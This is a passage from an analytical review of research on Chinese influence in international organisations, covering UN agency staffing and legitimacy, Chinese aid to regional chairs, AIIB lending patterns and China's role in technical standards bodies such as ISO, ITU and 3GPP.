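Arias and Hulvey had not expected American leadership to matter much, because people already know what the United States wants, but it lowered the UN's legitimacy by about half as much as Chinese leadership did. Part of the penalty therefore seems to apply to any great power that takes charge, and the rest to China in particular. Li argues, using the example of a judge on the International Court of Justice, that Americans can see an organisation as less legitimate when a national of a rival superpower holds a key position. Rivalry can't explain everything,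 though, because the UN's legitimacy also fell in Brazil, which is not a rival of China.

The surveys probably overstate the real-world effect. Arias and Hulvey put the key facts in bold, underlined italics and asked people to summarise the article, whereas most people don't know who runs the FAO. Switzerland is also a demanding comparison. A candidate from Senegal or Indonesia might do worse than a Swiss one too, in which case the penalty would not apply only to great powers.

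Legitimacy in this sense differs from legitimacy in Stone's theory, which means only that governments choose to stay. A government can remain in an agency that its voters distrust, but distrust makes it easier for politicians to withhold money. In 2020 the Trump administration paused funding for WHO after accusing it of spreading Chinese propaganda, although WHO's head was Ethiopian. If governments reacted the same way to Chinese heads, each post China won would be worth somewhat less, because the agency would have less money and support.

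### Jobs for compatriots

Another statistical study, covering 25 UN bodies from 1996 to 2022, tests whether a body employs more staff from a country after one of that country's nationals becomes head or deputy head.

The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes instead of levels, because countries that win top posts tend to be large and active in the UN and would have many staff anyway. Suppose that France's professional staff in an agency grows by 2 percent a year before a French national becomes deputy head and by 7 percent a year afterwards. Over the same period, growth for countries without a national at the top rises from 2 percent to 3. The estimated effect of the appointment is France's five-point increase minus the one-point increase elsewhere, or four percentage points.

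The calculation is only right if French staff growth would have moved in line with other countries' without the appointment. Researchers can't observe that, but they checked whether the countries were already diverging beforehand and found no sign of it. A government could still start a general push into an agency in a single year, campaigning for the top post while sponsoring junior staff, and the design would then attribute all the resulting staff growth to the new head.

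The estimated effect of having a national at the top is about 4 percent more professional staff a year, compared with average growth of about 2.3 percent. Two newer versions of the method, which allow the effect to differ between countries, also give a positive result. The study found no effect on general service staff, who do support work and are mostly hired locally. This makes it less likely that the agency was merely expanding its office in the leader's home country, since it would then have hired more general service staff too.

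A country with 100 professionals in an agency would gain roughly 20 in five years if the advantage repeated every year. That figure is probably too high, since some estimates show the gain shrinking after the leader arrives.

Money seems to be one way a leader's nationality affects staffing. Agencies received larger voluntary contributions from countries whose nationals led them, and countries that gave more got more staff. Donors can often nominate or assign people to the programmes they pay for. The leader's effect remained after the researchers took contributions into account, so money is only part of the explanation. It is also hard to know whether the leader caused the rise in contributions, because governments sometimes promise extra funds while campaigning for the post. The effect on staff looked stronger in agencies that depend more on voluntary money, but that difference could be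 due to chance.

The 4 percent figure is an average across all countries that held such a post, and the researchers did not estimate an effect for China alone. They did separate rich countries from developing ones, a group that includes China. The effect weakened after 2010 for rich countries, while for developing countries it was statistically significant only after 2010, when Chinese nationals won most of their top posts. It is reasonable to guess that China benefited, but this assumes that China resembles the other developing countries in the sample.

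Chinese nationals make up a small share of UN staff. *Chinese universities' special programs supporting talents to seek a United Nations career* reports 1,384 across the UN system in 2020, or 1.2 percent of the total, compared with 5,459 Americans.

On that study's figures, 4 percent more Chinese staff in every UN body would mean about 55 extra people a year, but China has never led more than a few bodies at a time. Chinese elites nonetheless see placing nationals in the international civil service, especially in its executive posts, as a way to gain influence, according to *Staffing the United Nations* (Fung and Lam, 2021).

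Countries that vote like the leader's country in the General Assembly also gained professional staff. This held even where the two countries had no common language, so the pattern isn't explained only by directors hiring people they find easy to work with. Agencies whose staff came from fewer countries tended to score worse on donors' performance reviews, but that comparison covers just 14 organisations and is only suggestive.

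### Paying whoever holds the chair

China can also try to influence officials from other countries. Alicia Chen's *Strategies of a Rising Power* (2025) studies the chairs of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union, which member states hold for one year. The chair speaks for the region and has a large say over what its members discuss. ASEAN's chair rotates in alphabetical order by country, and the African Union's rotates among five regions. China has little control over whose turn it is, so if a country receives more Chinese money in the year it holds the chair, the chair is probably the reason.

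Chen compared China's commitments to each country in the years that country held the chair with its commitments to the same country in other years, from 2000 to 2017. She separated money from government agencies, such as the Ministry of Commerce, from loans by state-owned banks. These banks include policy banks, which lend partly to support national economic strategy, and commercial banks, which mainly seek a return. The ranges in the table follow from her estimates and their standard errors.

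| Source of the money | Chair year compared with other years | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, to any recipient | 11 times as much | 2 to 58 times |
| Government agencies, to the host government | 8 times as much | 1.8 to 38 times |
| Policy banks | 3.7 times as much | 0.3 to 39 times |
| Commercial banks | 4.5 times as much | 0.2 to 85 times |

Chen describes the increase for host governments as seven times more money, or about $90 million on an average of $12 million. The ranges for both kinds of bank include 1, which would mean no change, but they are too wide to rule out a large effect on their own. Chen therefore compared banks with government agencies directly, in narrower samples of countries, and found that the banks responded significantly less.

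The direction of Chen's main result is more certain than its size. She added one dollar to each commitment before taking the logarithm, so that years with no money could stay in the data. This makes a country that goes from nothing to one small grant show an enormous proportional increase. The selection of the African Union's chair also isn't entirely random, because members choose a country from the region whose turn it is, and they passed over Sudan because of the conflict in Darfur. But the result held when Chen dropped Ethiopia and Laos, which had received unusually large sums as chairs.

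The funding affected by holding the chair is also a small part of Chinese lending and aid. Of the Chinese development finance in Africa that Chen attributes to agencies and banks, government agencies provided about 6 percent and policy banks provided most of the rest.

Cambodia's year as ASEAN chair shows what China might hope to get. In July 2012 Cambodia blocked ASEAN's joint statement because Vietnam and the Philippines wanted it to criticise Chinese conduct in the South China Sea. It was the first time in 45 years that the group had failed to issue one. Two months later China pledged more than $500 million in loans and grants and thanked Cambodia for its role as chair. Cambodia was already close to Beijing, so it might have blocked the statement without the money. Chen's statistics don't show whether money changes how chairs act either, because they measure only what China gave.

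Chen found that countries with a temporary seat on the UN Security Council did not receive more Chinese money, although studies of Western donors have found such an increase. Earlier studies of China conflict. Stone and colleagues, for example, found that Council members did receive more aid and investment. If Chen is right, China courts people who set agendas in regions it cares about rather than simply copying the American pattern.

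### How the findings fit together

Chen's result is compatible with the null result on UN projects because the money comes from different places. A Chinese ministry can direct its own grants as it likes, while an agency head who steered projects towards China's friends would have to get past donors, a governing body and the staff. A government that wants to reward a friend therefore has little reason to use UN projects instead of its own grants.

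The two findings about staff are also compatible. The experiment tested whether existing staff would change their choices for a new director, while the hiring study measured who gets hired. If Chwieroth is right that staff beliefs shape decisions, extra Chinese professionals could eventually matter more than the director who brought them in. The project data would show little of this, since they end in 2022, when the new staff would still have been fairly junior.

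Arias and Hulvey acknowledge that their project data could miss other kinds of influence, including over how agencies treat Taiwan. Their database would not include a decision to leave Taiwan out of a meeting, because that is not a project, or a change in an agency's purpose that affected every member alike. Zhao Houlin, for example, argued as head of the ITU that it should take on development as part of its mission. Foot and Haug find that China's influence in the UN is uneven across issues and mostly still at an early stage. An average over thousands of projects in 11 agencies is a poor way to detect such influence.

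## Whether AIIB loans follow China's interests

The AIIB ought to be easier for China to steer than a UN agency, because the bank is based in Beijing and its presidents have been Chinese. If China has used these advantages, the loan records should show it.

Researchers have looked for favouritism much as others did with the United States and the World Bank. They check whether countries closer to China are more likely to get loans, or get larger or faster ones, after allowing for factors such as population, income and infrastructure needs.

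The AIIB board's votes don't show whether its loans follow China's interests. *Not Two Worlds* (Huikuri and Shim 2026) reports that the directors have approved every proposal unanimously. A government, public agency or company first proposes a project, then staff screen it and design the loan with the borrower. Any favours would therefore come before the vote, as at the World Bank.

*Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as an instrument for Chinese influence* (Kaya, Kilby and Kay, 2021) named the two patterns that researchers look for. In supplementary multilateralism, a leading state uses an organisation to add to the ties it already has, for instance by rewarding its friends. In remedial multilateralism, it uses the organisation to reach countries with which its own ties are weak.

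Under these hypotheses, lending more to China's friends or more to countries with weaker ties would serve China, so only finding no relationship between lending and closeness to China would count against Chinese influence. The remedial pattern, in which countries with weaker ties receive more, could also arise because countries already borrowing heavily from Chinese state banks have less need of the AIIB. The supplementary pattern, in which friends receive more, would therefore be better evidence that China is steering the bank, although friendly governments might simply apply more often.

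### The first four years of loans

Kaya, Kilby and Kay analysed about 60 loans the AIIB had made by the end of 2019 and summarised their results in Good Authority's *The G-7 wants to mobilize new global financing as an alternative* (2021). Countries that traded less with China received more money, countries that owed China less were more likely to get a loan, and countries with less Chinese investment got loans approved sooner after joining. These results fit the remedial pattern, but a different tie predicts each outcome. The evidence would be stronger if one tie, such as trade, predicted all three.

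India is the AIIB's largest borrower. The bank approved a $750 million loan to India in 2020, while Indian and Chinese troops were fighting on their border. China has no veto over ordinary loans, but its director can't have voted against this one, because every approval has been unanimous.

Kaya and her co-authors suggest that China might prefer remedial lending, which favours countries that do not already support it, because an extra loan to a supporter gains it little and obvious favouritism would badly harm a new bank already under suspicion. They acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of Chinese interference. AIIB officials may have avoided China's friends so as not to look biased, in which case the pattern would reflect their caution rather than Beijing's strategy.

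In a master's thesis on India and the Philippines, Milto argues that the AIIB becomes especially active there when other channels of Chinese finance are blocked. China may be using the bank to get around the obstacle, but it is equally possible that governments that can't or won't borrow from China directly are willing to borrow from a bank with European shareholders.

### AIIB projects near Belt and Road projects

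Comparing countries would miss favouritism that affects only where projects go within each country. Kaya, Kilby and Pan (2023), in *Geoeconomics of Chinese Influence*, therefore examined whether AIIB projects cluster around Belt and Road Initiative projects. They argue that the initiative matters enough to Xi to be worth some risk, and that the AIIB is a cheap way to support it. Members pay in only a fifth of the bank's capital and China provides about 30 percent of that, so a dollar of AIIB lending ties up about six cents of Chinese money (0.2 × 0.3).

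An invented example shows how a link between Belt and Road projects and AIIB loans could stay hidden in national data. Four countries each have a northern and a southern province. Countries A and B have one Belt and Road project each, and C and D have two each, all in the north. The AIIB then funds one project in northern A and one in northern C. At the national level there is no pattern, because the AIIB funded half the countries with one Belt and Road project and half the countries with two. At the provincial level there is one, because the AIIB funded projects in half the provinces with Belt and Road projects and in none of the provinces without them.

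Kaya, Kilby and Pan studied 435 provinces in 19 borrowing countries from 2016 to 2020. For each province and year, they compared the number of new AIIB projects with the number of Belt and Road projects over the previous three years. They controlled for population, night-time light (a stand-in for economic activity) and World Bank infrastructure projects. Including World Bank projects is useful because whatever attracts one development bank to a province should also attract another.

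Provinces with more Belt and Road projects got more AIIB projects, but this pattern did not hold across countries. In some versions of the analysis, AIIB projects also tended to lie just across a border from Belt and Road projects. Kaya and her co-authors interpret these findings as discreet support for the initiative, of a kind China could plausibly deny.

The two links don't reliably appear together. In the full sample, only the link within provinces is significant. In the most demanding test, which allows for every fixed difference between provinces, that link disappears and only the cross-border one remains. The data may be too sparse for this test, since they cover five years and most provinces have no AIIB project in a given year.

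Clustering also doesn't show who chose the sites. Borrowers propose the projects, and a government developing a port would naturally take money for it from both lenders. Kaya and her co-authors reply that if projects merely complemented each other, AIIB projects should also cluster across the border from World Bank projects, and they don't. This check is reasonable but not decisive, because the Belt and Road Initiative is meant to create routes across borders. A road on the other side of a border is therefore more likely to connect with a Belt and Road project than with a typical World Bank project.

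One example used to support the theory is unconvincing. It treats rural roads that the AIIB funded in the Indian state of Gujarat and Belt and Road highways in Pakistan's Sindh province as parts of one regional network. But India and Pakistan keep that border closed to nearly all trade, so village roads in Gujarat do very little for a highway in Sindh. And because China hides its influence, according to the theory, even the lack of a link at the national level counts in the theory's favour.

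### Signs of political favour in later loans

Wang, Tang and Guo, in *AIIB*, studied many more loans. The bank had approved 284 projects by the time of their study. They analysed 273 loans, including some that were still proposals, and left out lending to China itself and projects spanning several countries. They expected economic and political ties with China to affect lending in opposite directions. China has many trading partners but few close allies, so they argued that it gains little from more trade ties and a lot from more political support.

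Wang and colleagues measured political closeness by UN votes, type of government and the official level of a country's partnership with Beijing. When they tested each tie separately, several were associated with getting a loan. If a country's trade with China was lower by 1 percent of its GDP, its chance of a loan the next year was about 1.4 percentage points higher. Countries that voted like China at the UN were also more likely to get a loan. When they put all the ties into one model, neither result was statistically significant and the sign on UN voting reversed.

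The full models contain nine political estimates, one for each combination of three measures of closeness and three outcomes: the chance of a loan, its size and the speed of approval. Only one estimate is significant at the 5 percent level, and it shows that less democratic countries were more likely to get a loan. If politics made no difference and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 percent.

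The evidence for economic ties is no stronger in the full models, where none of the nine estimates passes the same threshold. Trade comes closest. Each additional 1 percent of GDP in trade with China is associated with a loan about $4 million smaller, or 2 percent of the average loan of about $205 million. Wang and colleagues call the economic evidence strong and the political evidence tentative, but both look tentative in these models. However, the various ties overlap, so a model that includes all of them can easily miss a real effect.

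Another analysis covers lending from 2016 to 2024 and separates the decision to lend from the size of the loan. Countries that traded more with China and less democratic countries were more likely to get loans, which fits the supplementary pattern. Among the borrowers, close diplomatic partners and countries deep in debt to China got smaller loans, which fits the remedial pattern. The result on debt may be ordinary prudence, since a careful bank lends less to a country that already owes a lot. The result on trade is harder to explain because it is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found over almost the same years.

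### Lending to the World Bank's clients

Huikuri and Shim think a borrower's relationship with the World Bank matters more for getting AIIB projects than its relationship with China. They studied projects approved between June 2016 and May 2025, using a sample of 62 countries. A country was more likely to get a project if the World Bank had committed more money to it the year before. Trade with China, UN votes and membership of the Belt and Road Initiative made no detectable difference.

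In their view, China is using the AIIB to poach the World Bank's clients and so win influence at the centre of the American-led system. They consider two simpler explanations, that the same governments apply to both banks and that the AIIB copies a more experienced lender. They prefer poaching for several reasons:

- Countries were more likely to get AIIB projects while they held a rotating seat on the World Bank's board, even after allowing for World Bank lending.
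- The AIIB tended to send project leaders who had worked at Western-led organisations to countries that borrowed more from the World Bank.
- World Bank lending predicted AIIB loans to governments but not to private borrowers.
- AIIB projects followed the World Bank's lending for other purposes as well as for infrastructure.

The board seats are the best of this evidence, because seats often rotate by preset rules and a country's need for roads doesn't change when its turn comes. But a finance ministry with a director in Washington may also get better at preparing proposals, which would help it with any lender. The estimates for governments and private borrowers, 0.054 and 0.027, differ by only about one standard error, which is too little to show a real difference. Sending a World Bank veteran to a country that works mostly with the World Bank also makes sense as an ordinary staffing decision.

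In the same models, founding members were much more likely to get AIIB projects than countries that joined later, though Huikuri and Shim say little about this result. The founders joined despite US opposition, so this is the closest thing in the loan data to evidence that loyalty was rewarded. But governments that wanted to borrow also had the most reason to join early, and many founders are in Asia, where the bank does most of its lending.

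### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Loans covered | Economic ties to China | Political ties to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya and colleagues, by country | 2016–2019 | Weaker ties help | No advantage for friends |
| Kaya and colleagues, by province | 2016–2020 | Belt and Road projects nearby help | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | 2016–2024 | Weaker ties may help | Closer ties may help |
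| Two-stage analysis | 2016–2024 | Trade helps a country get a loan; debt makes it smaller | Close partners get smaller loans |
| Huikuri and Shim | 2016–2025 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

It is hard to tell whether AIIB loans follow China's interests, partly because there are few loans and one country has a large share of them. India accounts for 47 of the 273 loans that Wang and colleagues collected, or about one in six. It trades little with China for its size, has disputes with it and borrows heavily from the World Bank, so the results depend heavily on how a model treats India. Huikuri and Shim gave India a separate term in their main models.

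Studies also define "closeness" to China differently, using trade, UN votes or regime type. A country can trade heavily with China and vote against it at the UN, and an authoritarian government such as Vietnam's can have a bitter territorial dispute with Beijing. Results that differ between these measures needn't contradict each other, but the opposite results for trade do.

Co-financing, in which two or more banks fund one project, is probably the most serious complication. American University's *If US Attempts World Bank Retreat, AIIB Could Step In* (2025) notes that the AIIB shared a high proportion of its projects with other development banks, especially in its first years. According to IGCC's *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in a Fracturing Multilateral System*, other banks still lead over a third of the AIIB's portfolio, and it relies on them for joint checks on projects. In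 one case, the World Bank was to lend $300 million and the AIIB $200 million for a new state capital at Amaravati in India. When India withdrew its request to the World Bank, the AIIB pulled out too.

If the AIIB joins projects that the World Bank has already chosen, its loans will go to the World Bank's clients even if no one is trying to win those clients away. The loans may even go disproportionately to countries friendly to the United States, if Washington influenced the World Bank's choice. This could explain some of the remedial pattern in the early loans without any decision by Beijing.

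Finally, these studies mostly examine loans, not requests. As with the IMF, a country without a loan may have been refused or may never have asked. A list of every proposal that reached AIIB staff, including those they rejected, would do more to settle the argument than data on another few years of approved loans.

### Whether China is holding back for now

Kaya, Kilby and Kay raise the possibility that China is restraining itself while the AIIB builds a reputation and will act more freely later. They also suggest the opposite, that China will have fewer chances to interfere as the membership grows and the bureaucracy matures.

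China has reasons to restrain itself in the AIIB's early years. Kaya, Kilby and Pan list four possible consequences of visible interference: members might contribute less, rating agencies might downgrade the bank's bonds, other governments might trust China's self-restraint less, and China would find it harder to lead other organisations. Most of these reasons will still apply later. The bank will need a good credit rating to borrow cheaply in its twentieth year as much as in its second. Kaya, Kilby and Pan also argue that Chinese leaders, who expect to hold power for a long time, should give more weight to future consequences than an American administration does. If they are right, China's restraint should last.

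After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the AIIB put all proposed projects in Russia and Belarus on hold, although Russia is a close partner of Beijing and a founding member of the bank with about 6 percent of the votes. Huikuri and Shim take this as a sign that the bank put its standing with the financial world ahead of political alignment. The freeze shows that partnership with China doesn't guarantee loans, but it happened under intense international scrutiny, so it is weak evidence of how the bank handles routine lending.

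The best evidence that China is relaxing its restraint comes from the two-stage analysis, in which trade with China became more important to lending after the pandemic. This roughly fits a bolder China, but the pandemic also changed the kinds of loans the bank made. Wang and colleagues report that four of the bank's five largest loans were emergency loans of $750 million each, to India, Indonesia, the Philippines and Kazakhstan. The AIIB has also been lending more on its own, so later loans may reflect its own judgement more than the World Bank's.

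The restraint hypothesis can't be disproved without a date by which favouritism should appear, because a continued lack of it could always mean that China is still waiting. A fair test would run the same model on successive periods, leaving out pandemic loans and projects that another bank led. If China has been holding back, friendly countries should have a growing advantage, mostly in loans that the AIIB designs alone. The bank aims to double its annual lending to $17 billion by 2030, so researchers should have enough loans to check. They should also check whether lending to a country slows after it quarrels with Beijing, because Stone's theory predicts that interventions will be rare.

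### Fewer World Bank projects for the AIIB's founders

The AIIB can affect world politics even if China never influences a loan, because it gives governments another place to borrow. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2023), in *The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank*, tested this on 155 countries that had borrowed from the World Bank between 1992 and 2019, including 31 developing countries that helped found the AIIB. In the main model, these founders took on an average of 2.28 new World Bank infrastructure projects a year after the AIIB opened, 0.66 (about 22 percent) fewer than they otherwise would have.

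The founders' borrowing had followed a different path from other countries' before 2016, so a difference-in-differences comparison could have been misleading. Qian and colleagues instead estimated what each founder would have borrowed without the AIIB, using its own past borrowing and patterns common to many countries. The estimates closely matched actual borrowing until 2016. They also tested a false opening date of 2014 and found almost no effect in the years before the AIIB actually opened.

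Qian and colleagues concluded that AIIB founders had fewer World Bank infrastructure projects because they were turning away from the Bank, while Huikuri and Shim describe the drop as punishment by the World Bank or the United States. Only infrastructure projects fell, and punishment would probably have hit other projects too. The World Bank also didn't toughen its conditions for founders, and a World Bank specialist told Qian and colleagues that the Bank had tried to win projects back. Washington may still have wanted to punish founders while World Bank staff wanted to keep them as clients, and the two pressures may have partly cancelled out.

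The drop in World Bank projects also appeared among founders that had not yet borrowed from the AIIB, and it remained when Qian and colleagues added AIIB projects to the World Bank total. The founders were therefore not just replacing one bank's projects with the other's. Some governments may have been waiting for quicker AIIB loans with fewer conditions. The AIIB took about seven months on average to move a project from concept to approval, while the World Bank took over two years from concept to first payment. The World Bank figure covers more of the process, so the difference in speed is smaller than the gap between these figures.

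The effect was largest in 2017, smaller in 2018, and indistinguishable from zero by 2019. Qian and colleagues could show with confidence that the number of projects fell, but not that the amount of money did. Their finding is compatible with Huikuri and Shim's, because a large World Bank client is still large after cutting its projects by a fifth.

In Stone's terms, the AIIB has improved its members' outside option at the World Bank, which makes it riskier for the United States to override decisions there too often. China faces the same constraint in the AIIB. India, Indonesia and Turkey can also borrow from the World Bank, so China would risk losing some of the AIIB's best borrowers if it openly turned the AIIB against them.

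## China in technical standards bodies

China holds a veto in the AIIB but not in technical standards bodies. In most of them it has one vote among dozens, and in the body that writes mobile network standards, companies hold the votes. Most standards are also voluntary, so manufacturers could ignore a bad one that a government pushed through.

### How engineers agree on a standard

A standard usually begins as a proposal from a company or a national delegation. If enough members support it, a committee takes it on and engineers argue over successive drafts. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) gives a range of 18 months to three years or longer for this process. Most committees look for consensus, meaning that no serious objection remains, and vote only to break a deadlock or confirm a final text.

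The main bodies are the ITU's standards arm (ITU-T), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the standards for mobile networks.

| Body | Who votes | What approval takes |
|---|---|---|
| ITU-T | States, though companies can join, draft and speak | Consensus in a study group; states must approve texts that affect regulation or policy |
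| ISO and IEC | One national body per country | Two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| 3GPP | Member companies and other organisations | Consensus, or 71 percent of the votes cast |

The Standardization Administration of China, a government agency, represents China at ISO and IEC. Its American counterpart is a private non-profit. *Extraction Of Technical Information From Normative Documents Using Automated Methods* (2018) explains that a country can set up a new ISO committee only if two-thirds of the voting national bodies support it and at least five of those supporters promise to take part actively. China therefore needs at least four other national bodies to commit to taking part in any new committee it proposes.

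Companies join 3GPP through one of seven national or regional standards organisations. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) describes 3GPP's work as contribution-driven, meaning that members must write up the ideas they want adopted. According to Clingendael's *Standardisation in practice*, the ITU sets the requirements for each generation of mobile networks and approves standards that meet them, but leaves the writing of those standards to others.

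Voluntary standards can acquire legal force. WTO rules require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a government that gets the ITU to adopt a standard can use it to defend a domestic regulation.

### Where influence comes in

Whoever writes the early drafts of a standard has a large effect on the final version, because other members mostly react to the existing text. Drafting takes a lot of skilled labour, which favours big companies and governments that pay for it.

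Committee chairs decide whether members have reached consensus or need to vote, and they are the first to hear complaints about breaches of procedure. Baron and Kanevskaia write in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* that some chairs have delayed or stalled discussions. At ISO and IEC, each committee has one national body as its secretariat. The secretariat runs the committee's daily business, strongly influences its agenda and nominates its chair.

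A large delegation helps China most in committees that work by consensus, because its members can follow every parallel discussion and talk to every other delegate. It helps less in an ISO ballot, where China has one vote regardless of how many engineers it sends.

Patent royalties are another reason to take part. When a standard requires patented technology, most bodies ask the patent owner to license it on fair and reasonable terms, but the royalties can still be large. Companies therefore propose methods they have already patented.

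A standard matters more if many countries adopt it, and poor countries mostly adopt standards that others have written. The World Bank's *International standards proliferate reshaping global economy* (2025) reports that developing countries sit, on average, on fewer than a third of ISO's technical committees. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) shows that in 2024 the national bodies of high-income countries sent an average of 525 delegates to ISO committee meetings, while those of low-income countries sent an average of 9.

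### Counting China's posts and proposals

The table compares China with the three countries that have traditionally led this work. The ISO figures come from Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*, and the IEC figures from Barrett (2024), in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*. SESEC compiled the figures for ITU-T and 3GPP.

| Measure | China | United States | Germany | Japan |
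|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO committees joined, March 2025 | 778 | 562 | 721 | 665 |
| ISO committee secretariats, March 2025 | 90 | 92 | 134 | 84 |
| IEC committee secretariats, 2024 | 15 | 27 | 38 | 24 |
| Share of ITU-T rapporteurs, who lead work on a single topic, around 2020 | 29% | 5% | 4% | 8% |
| 3GPP chairs and vice-chairs, October 2021 | 20 | 12 | not given | not given |

China is strongest in the ITU, where states have the most control, and weakest in the IEC. By April 2026 it held 95 ISO secretariats, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found no Chinese nationals among ISO's principal officers or the IEC's senior leaders. Barrett also counted the people who lead ISO's working groups. By that count, China rose from 21 leadership posts in 1998 to 373 in 2023, the third-highest total. OECD members still held 84 percent of these posts.

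China made 505 proposals to ISO and IEC in 2025, about 16 percent more than in 2024, according to *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著* (Li Chunjian, 2026), a report in the official newspaper Guangming Daily. It also led the writing of 285 standards that the two bodies published that year. ISO and IEC published 1,882 standards in 2023, so if their output has stayed about the same, China led roughly 15 percent of it in 2025. The two bodies publish too little data on proposals and votes to compare China properly with other countries.

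Sources disagree on even the basic totals. Sheehan and Feldgoise put China third in 2021, with seats on 668 ISO committees, while SESEC's *Participation in ISO* puts it first that November, with 732. Li reports 1,740 Chinese proposals during the five-year plan that ended in 2025. SESEC's *Major Outcomes of China’s International Standardization During 14th Five-Year Plan*, also based on official Chinese figures, reports 880 new ones. The definitions may differ, but neither source explains the gap.

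A more serious problem is that a count gives every committee the same weight, whether it is an ISO committee on self-driving cars or one on sewing needles. National totals also don't show who pays the experts. Barrett points out that an American company with offices in several countries can support engineers on several national delegations.

Counts of technical papers can mislead too. PYMNTS (2024) reported that six companies, including Huawei and ZTE of China, wrote 54 percent of the nearly one million contributions to 3GPP since work on 5G began. Which company leads depends on the measure. Fierce Network's *Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia lead in 5G contributions* describes an assessment in which Huawei submitted the most papers, Ericsson held the most chairs and Nokia had the highest share of papers approved. Qualcomm (2018), an American rival of Huawei, calls contribution counting "a flawed practice".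 Qualcomm has an interest in saying so, but it is right that the counts treat a minor correction and a major invention as equal.

### Plans, targets and subsidies

In 2018 the Standardization Administration of China began a research project called China Standards 2035. Clingendael treats it as a strategy for shaping global standards in emerging technologies. Sheehan and Feldgoise instead describe a project that mainly recommended a stronger role for industry within a state-guided system. They write that its recommendations caused intense infighting in the bureaucracy and that the government never fully adopted them.

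The national standards strategy of October 2021 has more authority because the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued it jointly. It calls for 85 percent of China's domestic standards to match international ones. Barrett notes that this could mean adopting more foreign standards or getting more Chinese ones accepted abroad. Adopting foreign standards would make China's market easier for foreign firms to enter, while getting Chinese ones accepted would require more lobbying. Sheehan and Feldgoise consider the target unrealistic either way.

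The government also pays companies to take part. Fuchs's *Cooperation and contestation* lists state subsidies and numerical targets for proposals among China's methods. Officials also solicit projects. SESEC's *China Launches Call for 2026 ISO Standard Projects* (2025) describes an open call in which China's market regulator encouraged organisations that had recently won ISO secretariats or chairs to propose whole sets of standards in new fields.

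Participants told Sheehan and Feldgoise that Chinese members make dozens of poor proposals in ITU-T subcommittees, often just to collect the subsidy paid for each one. Committees usually reject them quickly, but the volume slows everyone down, and some American companies have left ITU-T because of it. The subsidies may therefore have increased China's share of the work there while making the work less valuable. They also make the growth in Chinese proposals a poor measure of growth in influence.

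### WAPI, rejected in 2006

In 2003 the Chinese government announced that Wi-Fi equipment sold in China would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security system that checks which devices may join a wireless network and encrypts their traffic. The encryption method was secret, and foreign manufacturers could get it only by working with one of a few Chinese companies that the government had licensed, some of which were their competitors. After American protests, China suspended the requirement in 2004 and sought international approval for WAPI instead.

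China proposed WAPI, its security standard for wireless networks, to the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. The committee also had a rival proposal, 802.11i, from the engineers' association IEEE. In March 2006 the committee's national bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. China accused IEEE of unfair lobbying, but the result stood.

The state clearly directed this campaign, since it had written WAPI into law before asking other countries to accept it. The licensed companies stood to gain, but Chinese firms that exported Wi-Fi equipment had little reason to want two incompatible systems. WAPI and 802.11i both fixed serious flaws in early Wi-Fi security, but manufacturers were already using 802.11i, and outsiders could not examine WAPI's cipher until China published it in early 2006.

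China later achieved part of its aim for WAPI, its wireless security standard, without winning a vote. From about 2009, its regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. Foreign manufacturers, including Apple, added it because access to the Chinese market was worth more to them than the cost of a second security system.

### Polar codes, 2016

A channel code adds extra bits to a transmission so that the receiver can correct errors. In 2016, 3GPP had to choose codes for 5G. Qualcomm and many others supported low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which date from the 1960s. Huawei supported polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan had published in 2009. Some companies wanted to keep the turbo codes of 3G and 4G.

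At a meeting in Lisbon in October, 3GPP chose LDPC for long blocks of data. In Reno in November, it extended LDPC to the rest of the data channel, which carries nearly all the traffic. It chose polar codes for the control channel, which carries short instructions on how and when phones should transmit. Chinese media celebrated the choice of polar codes as a victory, although Huawei had wanted them for data as well.

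Huawei had spent years researching and patenting polar codes, so its commercial interest is enough to explain its campaign. There was also a good technical case for the codes, because they work well for short messages and Arıkan had proved that they can approach the theoretical limit on reliable transmission. A 71 percent voting threshold also encourages compromise, since any group with more than 29 percent of the votes can block a proposal.

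Most of the evidence of political pressure comes from after the meetings. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, had supported LDPC in Lisbon and polar codes in Reno. In 2018 Chinese internet users accused it of betraying the country by supporting LDPC, and its founder publicly defended its patriotism. Huawei thanked Lenovo for its support. Chinese firms had evidently been free to disagree in Lisbon, but any that watched the uproar would have thought harder about doing so again.

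### Facial recognition at the ITU

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned China Telecom, were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. The ITU approved several Chinese-drafted video surveillance standards in this period.

The companies had ordinary commercial reasons for this work. A manufacturer whose products already match an ITU standard can advertise this and may find it easier to win public contracts abroad. The Chinese state was the industry's biggest customer and subsidised standards work, but neither fact shows that it ordered these proposals. The standards were technically undemanding, because they mainly listed functions that a surveillance system should have. The main objection was ethical. Engineers in a forum with few experts on privacy or human rights were writing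 requirements for systems that identify people in public.

Some countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East base policy on ITU standards, so ITU approval may have helped Chinese exporters. The size of any effect is hard to determine because Chinese cameras were already cheap and popular.

### New IP, from 2019

In September 2019 Huawei, two state-owned phone companies and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU develop "New IP", a replacement for the protocol that carries data across the internet. They argued that future uses such as remote surgery would need limits on delay that the existing internet can't guarantee.

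The consultancy OXIL says New IP would have introduced protocols incompatible with the existing ones. Critics also feared that it would give network operators, and the governments overseeing them, more control over who could connect. They were as worried about the choice of the ITU as the forum as they were about the design. Internet protocols normally come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers take part as individuals, whereas states have the final say in the ITU.

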